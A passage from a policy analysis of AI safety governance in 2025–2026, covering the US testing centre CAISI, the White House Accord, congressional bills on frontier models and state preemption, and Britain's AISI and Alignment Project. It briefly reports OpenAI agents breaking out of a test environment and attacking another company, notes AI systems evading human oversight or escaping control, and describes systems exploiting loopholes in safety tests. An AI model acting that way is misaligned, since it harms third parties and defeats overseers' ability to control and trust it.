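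The Action Plan then gave CAISI a part in more than a dozen actions. Besides the testing and research already described, CAISI was to help write security standards for data centres, share information about threats to infrastructure, track foreign AI projects and prepare for AI incidents. ABC News reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. AI Forge's $40 million equals four years of CAISI's funding. Bills in Congress would give CAISI more.

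The centre also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 it hired a director, whom the administration fired within days. The replacement, presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director in early May, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director. In August, NIST identified its head as Arvind Raman, who was also responsible for the rest of the institute, including a project to increase American drone production tenfold in two years.

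By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that the company did not consider government testing a serious threat, but there are innocent explanations for its support. A competent public tester can spot risks that a company has missed and reassure the company's customers.

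The halt in publication matters more for CAISI than it would for a regulator, which may do useful work in private because it can fine a company or block a product. CAISI can do neither, so its main way to put pressure on a developer is to tell the public what it found. It has good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a working method for making a weapon, and companies may share unreleased models only in confidence. Those reasons justify leaving out details, but they don't obviously justify publishing nothing.

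The Associated Press compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and then prescribe national safety standards. CAISI only ever tested and published results, and by the autumn it had stopped publishing them. AI testing is also less mature than crash testing. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for checking how safely agents act in the real world, even for a simple job like booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

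In the autumn of 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Around the same time, officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

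Critics fear that the administration could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts because the institutions are powerful. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The second view deserves some weight. A $10 million unit inside a standards institute is easy to overlook, and other agencies are more likely to lend it the specialists and secret information it needs if the White House asks. Its old position also gave it little protection, since the commerce secretary had rewritten its mission and its director had lost the job within days. But by early November, despite the closer tie, the centre still had no permanent director, had not resumed publishing and was still on $10 million. More money and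 staff would help the public only if the centre could also report results that embarrass a favoured company or the president.

### An order, an accord and a task force

The administration took further steps in 2026, as AI agents grew more capable and their failures more alarming. Around the beginning of June, Trump signed an executive order on early government access to models. Shortly afterwards, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called the weaponisation of models concerning and said that companies had a responsibility to safeguard them against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

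An executive order directs federal officials. It can impose a duty on a company only under a power that Congress has granted, as when Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for his reporting requirement. Without such a power, the government still needs the developer's consent to get early access to a model, as it does under CAISI's agreements.

On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) names the six as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord calls on companies to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their frontier models during training and deployment, and to maintain safeguards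 against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to technical systems. Each company is to keep an internal monitoring team, pay for independent outside assessments, and set up an independent board committee to receive the assessments and make sure the company fixes any failings.

In principle, this improves on the Seoul commitments of 2024, under which the companies judged themselves. Outside assessors and a board committee could catch a failing that the engineers had missed or chosen to ignore. But the company chooses and pays the assessor. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit what evaluation firms see and can do without them entirely.

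The accord is voluntary, and the administration calls it "morally binding". Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies, and more than five weeks later his administration still hadn't said how it would monitor them. A company that skipped its audit would break its promise, which might hurt its standing with customers and investors. The FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but the Action Plan tells it to avoid theories of liability that burden AI innovation.

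The accord also leaves CAISI's role unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are being encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders to do it. One answer is that a government laboratory can use classified knowledge and test every company the same way, but it would have to be given that job and the money to do it.

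The order on terminology, signed the same day, did bind federal officials. It instructs them to use "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents, to the extent the law allows, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. For now, the new term covers the same technologies that federal law defines as artificial intelligence.

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches and hacks. The White House has separately asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on risks, but neither effort places new duties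 on companies.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to the appointment of Clayton to lead the force and Michael to serve on it. He sees the administration treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His concern fits the record so far, since the Action Plan justified its safety research on military grounds and CAISI has gone quiet.

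Still, the force is the closest thing in the administration's policy to a first step toward binding rules. Lawmakers and some AI executives had been pressing for stronger safeguards, and the force, which studies how companies report hacks, could recommend making those reports mandatory. Its 120-day term runs into early 2027, and its charter allows the administration to extend the work or assign it to someone else.

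## Bills in the US Congress that pair federal testing money with limits on state law

In March 2025, while the White House was preparing the AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent it a proposal asking for relief from state AI laws in exchange for working voluntarily with a federal testing body. If the government had agreed, developers would have escaped state rules without taking on a federal duty.

The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would authorise $300 million over three years for CAISI and stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. Unlike OpenAI's earlier proposal, it would also impose binding federal duties on the largest developers. Its sponsors then moved those duties into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Congress had passed neither by the end of November 2026.

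### Attempts to block state laws

The first big push in Congress was a proposal by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, to use the 2025 budget bill to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. States that enforced them anyway would have lost federal funding, according to Alan Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has fought every such attempt. The proposal set no federal rule, and LawAI, a legal research group, describes the moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to strike the moratorium.

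Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead". Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the defence bill for fiscal 2026 and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The defence act that Congress passed in December did contain AI provisions, but *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes them as covering how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

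Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for a federal broadband programme's funds for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding their own discretionary grants. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would leave child safety laws alone.

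An executive order can't repeal a state law. It can direct federal agencies to sue or withhold grants, but the law stays in force until a court or Congress overrides it. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, made this point and said his state would keep regulating AI. The federal agencies were also slow. By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up the task force, but the Commerce Department hadn't finished the review of state laws that the order had given it 90 days to complete, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

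Still, one state did retreat when Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version, which relies mainly on notices, dropped many safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests that federal pressure may weaken a state law even without a preemption statute, though it doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

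In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for such a statute. In a four-page framework, it called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and favored existing agencies over a new AI regulator.

### Testing and research money in the June draft

Three months later, two members of the House of Representatives published a much longer answer. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, had supported the ten-year moratorium. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had wanted more federal oversight of AI. According to LawAI, Obernolte compromised by accepting substantial federal rules and Trahan by accepting a broad bar on state rules. They released the 269-page text on 4 June with four co-sponsors, two from each party. It is a discussion draft, a bill that sponsors publish for comment before introducing it.

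The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. The centre would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, study interpretability and resistance to attack, and write voluntary standards. It could also pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows.

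CAISI could not spend all of this on research, however. The authorisation covers the centre's own work and the cost of running the draft's binding rules, including licensing the auditors who would inspect AI companies. The draft does not divide the sum between the two.

Other parts of the draft are closer to ordinary research policy. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Department of Energy and NIST would set up a testbed programme where national laboratories and companies could evaluate AI systems together. The White House science office would run prize competitions on subjects including interpretability. The draft would also make the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data, permanent in law. The summary gives an annual sum only for CAISI.

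Even if Congress had passed the draft unchanged, it would still have had to appropriate CAISI's $100 million in a separate act, and it could have provided all, some or none of the money. Fiscal 2027, the first year the draft would have covered, began on 1 October 2026 with no authorisation in place.

The draft partly addresses this. CAISI could charge fees to the auditors it licensed and to large frontier developers, and spend the proceeds "without further appropriation". The fees could pay for the centre's evaluation work as well as its regulatory work, so it might have money for evaluations even if it never received the $100 million. A tester that relies on voluntary agreements would struggle to charge such fees, since a company that objected could stop cooperating.

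One clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gave CAISI for the centre's work to regulate the company's related activity. This might encourage companies to be candid. But read literally, the clause would stop officials from acting on some of the best evidence they had, and it is hard to reconcile with CAISI's duty under the same draft to refer audit findings to the attorney general.

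Congress could also fund CAISI without limiting state law. In June the House Science Committee advanced a narrower bill to write the centre into law, which would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename or redirect it. Obernolte and Trahan took their CAISI text from an older bipartisan measure, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). They combined it with preemption as part of a political bargain, not because testing required it.

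### What developers would have to do

The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that develop such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it sets its risk thresholds, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

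The Seoul signatories promised frameworks like this in 2024. The draft would turn that promise into a legal duty. Every six months, a licensed outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Auditors would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

To be adequate, a framework must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will, in certain ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Those ways include helping someone make a biological weapon and escaping its developer's control. Nobody yet has a reliable method for weighing a model's commercial and scientific benefits against a small chance of mass death. Auditors would need the kind of research that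 CAISI does, so the testing money would complement the rule.

Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model, within 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. A company that broke these rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and a court could order it to comply.

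### What states would lose

In exchange, no state could keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States would keep their general laws and their power to regulate how people and businesses use AI. Trahan's office gave two examples of California laws the draft would preempt: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which concerns watermarks on AI content.

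Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said in a list of questions and answers that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, which resemble those in the state laws, but the states could no longer enforce or strengthen their own versions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself doesn't distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

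The timing favours the companies at first. They would have up to a year after the draft became law to publish a framework and hire an auditor, while the bar on state laws has no such delay. The federal duties and the bar would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Without renewal, the main duties would apply for only about two years, and states would then regain their powers.

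### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Labour unions and consumer groups publicly opposed the draft within hours, Tech Times reports. So did the House Democratic Commission on AI, according to DLA Piper, even though three of the six sponsors were Democrats. Some industry groups also opposed it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

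Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn existing state protections, which legislators can build on, into a maximum. He said states have often acted on technology while Congress stalled. Three years is also a long time in AI, and a state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models would have to persuade Congress to deal with it.

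Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces, and that many states had already done more for children and consumers.

On paper, most of those child safety and consumer laws would survive, because they govern products that people already use. But the line between building a model and using it is hard to draw. A state might bar chatbots from giving children advice on self-harm. That rule governs use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply and could argue in court that the state was regulating development.

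The sponsors replied that standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection belong at the federal level because the federal government can apply them better. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican co-sponsor, warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws could make the United States fall behind China. The argument for uniformity is strongest for frontier models, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a separate version for Illinois.

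The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumed and no independent body has confirmed. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and frontier safety laws are only a few of the 131 AI bills that states enacted in 2025.

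LawAI joked that the draft was a true compromise because everyone hated it, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, the six sponsors of the June draft introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which replaced the draft's part on frontier safety. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that he had backed the draft to develop a better bill, and that advice from researchers and civil society had produced one.

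The sponsors had divided the draft because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they split it into 11 bills and that over the summer the House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The split left most of the research provisions in different bills from the limits on state law.

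The table compares the June draft with the July bill, using the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
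| Outside checks | Licensed auditor every six months | Annual audit of compliance; the very largest developers also need a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to halt a model | None in the sponsors' summary | The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws barred | Any law specifically regulating model development, for three years | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting |
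| Federal money | $100 million a year authorised for CAISI, plus fees | No authorised sum in the sponsors' summary; large developers pay registration fees |

The biggest addition is the commerce secretary's power to halt a model. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, or a final order lasting 90 days that could be renewed only on a new finding of danger. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and criminal charges if it did so wilfully. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. This protects companies from ad hoc intervention but leaves the decision to one political appointee.

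The bill would also move the regulatory work from CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors. The new office would need staff who understand frontier models. Registration fees would cover only a small part of its costs, so Congress would probably have to fund the rest.

The July bill would replace state duties with federal ones, and research money is no longer part of the bargain. Its preemption clause is also narrower. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at the existing frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, although its ban on "new substantive obligations" could be read to spare laws already in place.

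The bill appeared the same week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but predicted that neither safety advocates nor large technology companies would be entirely happy with it.

OpenAI's public position also changed. Reuters reported that the company called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, eighteen months after offering the government voluntary cooperation. Like the earlier offer, a single national rule can free a company from state laws, but it would also impose a binding federal duty.

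### The rewrite after the election

Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the House could recombine the separate bills for a floor vote in December. He had little time because bills not passed by the end of that Congress, in early January 2027, would expire. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, saw a chance for quick progress because, he said, both safety advocates and large developers already supported disclosure and outside audits.

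In the November election, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House. Trahan would need fewer Republican votes if she waited for the new Congress. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. This change largely meets Carson's objection to the June draft.

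*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting. It would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might proceed without him.

A federal floor removes much of the industry's reason to support the bill, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones. The revised bill would also need a way to decide which state laws are more protective. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal government but weaker audits, a court could reasonably call its law either stronger or weaker. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

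## The United Kingdom: an alignment research fund and a delayed bill

The Labour Party won Britain's general election in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. By the end of November 2026 its government still hadn't introduced the bill. By then it had made AISI the best-funded public AI testing body in the world and set up an alignment research fund that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon support.

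The bill was already late when ministers launched the fund, and they did not present the fund as a reason to drop it. They came closer to citing AISI's testing as such a reason when a parliamentary committee asked why nobody in Britain had to approve an AI model before its release.

### The promised bill

The bill would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. That would have made the voluntary arrangement agreed at Bletchley a legal duty. The duty would have been similar to the EU AI Office's compulsory access, but much weaker than the power to block releases, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness reported the government as saying the bill would deal with "tomorrow's models, not today's", and complained that so narrow a law would do little about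 systems like ChatGPT.

Early in 2025 the government delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest. Computing reports that ministers feared a backlash from the new Trump administration and worried that the law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Vance's warning in Paris to governments that were "tightening the screws" on American technology firms must have strengthened their fear of a backlash.

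It isn't clear how far the bill had progressed before it was delayed. One senior Labour source told the Guardian that there were still "no hard proposals", while another source suggested that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas. The proposed rule therefore consisted of a manifesto pledge and perhaps an unpublished draft, which is more than a general wish for guardrails but much less than the detailed bills in the US Congress.

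No bill appeared in the summer of 2025, and the same witness had heard that the public consultation would slip into the new year. In May 2026 the government instead announced a "regulating for growth" bill in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. That bill would let businesses try out new products in controlled trials.

A few weeks later, on 4 June, the Conservative peer Lord Harper asked in the House of Lords why ministers had dropped their commitment to legislate on AI. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, so the government prefers to regulate AI at the point of use (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026).

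That answer is reasonable for a hospital or a bank, where a regulator already knows what can go wrong, but it doesn't work for the companies in Labour's manifesto. A model that its developer is still testing in the laboratory has no point of use and no sector regulator. The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test of this kind.

### AISI's budget and its new name

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. The UK government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, presumably to cover several years. The institute employs more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to leave AI companies, universities and safety organisations.

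The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. A year later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, explained the change to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers. He said his account was second-hand because the change came before his time. According to the committee's transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that AI increasingly affected national security and that ministers wanted the institute to keep this in mind. He also thought the name had helped to attract certain kinds of staff.

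Within six months of the name change, the institute had launched a fund for research into AI systems that escape human control, so the change did not end work on that subject.

### The Alignment Project

The fund, called the Alignment Project, opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. For such a small field, £15 million (about $20 million) was a lot of money. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

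The fund had grown to more than £27 million by February 2026, when ministers announced its first grants at the New Delhi summit. The grants went to about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages roughly £450,000 a project. The whole fund equals about five months of AISI's budget.

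Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers can also get credits for cloud computing and for querying commercial models through an API. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered up to £5 million of computing credits at the launch. These credits matter because most university departments can't afford experiments on large models. The institute's alignment researchers help applicants shape their projects and are available to discuss the work as it proceeds. Start-ups with a commercial idea can seek investment from the private funders in the coalition.

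Seven outside experts advise on the fund's research priorities, including Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*. Two others, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, particularly want mathematical proofs. Lincoln argues on the AI Security Institute's website for the fund that guarantees of alignment suit a setting where a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". In other words, if developers train a system to score well on a safety test, it may learn to exploit any loophole in the test, so a good score proves little. A proof would also cover situations that nobody thought to test, provided its assumptions hold in the real world. That is a large proviso because a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as safe behaviour, and people often can't supply one.

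The fund also invites researchers from other fields. Marcelo Mattar, an adviser who works on psychology and neural science, thinks studying human intelligence can guide the design of aligned systems. Other applicants might come from information theory or learning theory.

Britain spends more on a separate programme called Safeguarded AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, announced it in 2024 with £59 million. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, says the agency joined the Alignment Project partly because it hoped to find partners for work on "mathematically rigorous" assurances about advanced AI. This work would complement ARIA's own programme.

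By the end of November 2026, the first grant holders had had about nine months, which is too short a time to judge their research and certainly too short for its findings to have shaped a law. A second round would have helped to keep the field growing. In February the government said that this round would open in the summer, but AISI has since said on its website that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes.

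### Support from the companies a bill would bind

OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution is about a fifth of the fund. Anthropic and Amazon backed the project with computing from the start, and Microsoft joined in February 2026. A British frontier AI law would probably bind most or all of these companies. Some advisers also have ties to developers. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

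The government is more likely to become dependent on the developers than to be bought off by them, because the sums are small. AISI already relies on the developers' goodwill to see their models before release, and now it also relies on some of them for research money and computing. A minister who proposed a law the developers disliked would have more to lose. A researcher with API credits from a company might hesitate before starting a project that could embarrass it. The government could reduce these risks by publishing who chose each project and requiring grant holders to publish their results.

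There is a good case for taking the money anyway. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that no single organisation could solve the hardest alignment problems and that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". If OpenAI spent the £5.6 million on its own staff, it would decide what they studied and which findings the public saw. A grant through AISI pays researchers outside the company, and most of the fund's money comes from others, including public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia and several philanthropic funders.

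Paying for research does not show that a company opposes regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States seven months after it joined the fund.

A law could also require the companies to contribute, so that they couldn't withdraw their support over a new rule. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would charge large developers registration fees, and Parliament could impose a levy to pay for the same grants.

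### Did ministers offer research in place of a law?

At the fund's launch, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, argued that alignment research would keep the public safe and make AI reliable enough to improve growth and public services. He did not mention the bill. When the fund expanded in February 2026, Narayan said that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Neither man suggested that research made a law unnecessary. A few days later, the human rights committee asked Narayan whether Britain still led the international discussion of AI safety, and he cited the fund as evidence that it did.

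At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain has no system for approving AI before release like the one it has for medicines. Narayan replied that regulators mostly check after a product's release whether it complies with the law, but that the government had also built AISI, which assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

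Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, then asked whether the government planned to give AISI a basis in statute. Narayan said no other institute in the world had such good access to unreleased models. He said he had seen no reason to think that changing its design would improve that access, but he would keep the question under review.

This is the closest a British minister came to treating public testing as a substitute for a rule, but a "starting position" leaves room for a later law. The reported reasons for the delay were American anger and lost investment, which would have applied even if AISI had never existed.

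In 2024 the government planned to require companies by law to submit their models to AISI for testing. The plan stalled, but by then AISI had become good enough at getting companies to submit models voluntarily that a minister could argue it didn't need the legal requirement. This success made the bill easier to delay, even if it wasn't the reason ministers delayed it.

### What voluntary access achieves

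AISI had tested more than 30 models by June 2026. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their models' safeguards in response to AISI's findings. The institute also passes its findings to the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre so they can prepare for new kinds of attack. A law giving the same testers access to the same models wouldn't necessarily have achieved more.

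But in September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the new version of a model already known for its hacking ability.

Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the withholding as Anthropic's second refusal within a month to submit a model.

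AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, and said that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that were big jumps in capability (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). AISI's pre-release testing of Astra is a little hard to reconcile with the American official's account, unless the US government had finished its own tests first.

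Narayan argued in February that AISI didn't need a statute because its access was so good. Seven months later, a foreign government interrupted that access with a request. A British legal duty would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse the request, or at least something to negotiate with.

However, the British duty might not have secured access to the model. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a duty that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. If the duty applied to any developer that does business in Britain, Anthropic would have had to choose which government to obey, and the US government has far more power over the company.

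The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models again. They included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Diplomacy had restored AISI's access within three weeks, without a law. But AISI still depends on both the developers and Washington for that access, and either could refuse again.

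### Pressure for a bill in autumn 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. The government's 7 September update on AI policy still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It objected that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop the release of a dangerous one, and that AISI has no statutory power.

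The committee wanted a single AI regulator that could penalise companies, and prior approval for systems with a high risk of violating human rights. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, so its bill would cover far more than the handful of developers that Labour's manifesto proposed to regulate. But it also dealt with frontier AI. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, among the activities the committee proposed to ban.

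Narayan was unconvinced, and said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer can train a model on its own or licensed material, but if it copies other material without permission, it risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban.

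A bigger weakness in Narayan's argument is that Britain's exposure comes largely from models that American companies train abroad. A limit on training inside Britain would not cover those models. In the closest Britain has had to a test case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of its image generator, then dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The duty expected in 2024, to hand over models for testing, was instead meant for the companies that build them.

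Two weeks later Narayan sounded readier to legislate. In a speech at Imperial College London he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but the state couldn't enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. "And we won't look to law alone." The comparison is a good argument for AISI, but its experts, unlike the factory inspectors, have no law to enforce.

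The same day, the government said it would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament and was meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It would also explore changes to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan told developers not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks, a commitment the Seoul signatories had made in 2024.

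Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute noticed the tentative wording and said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Even the incident reports might have to come from the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack rather than the company whose model carried it out.

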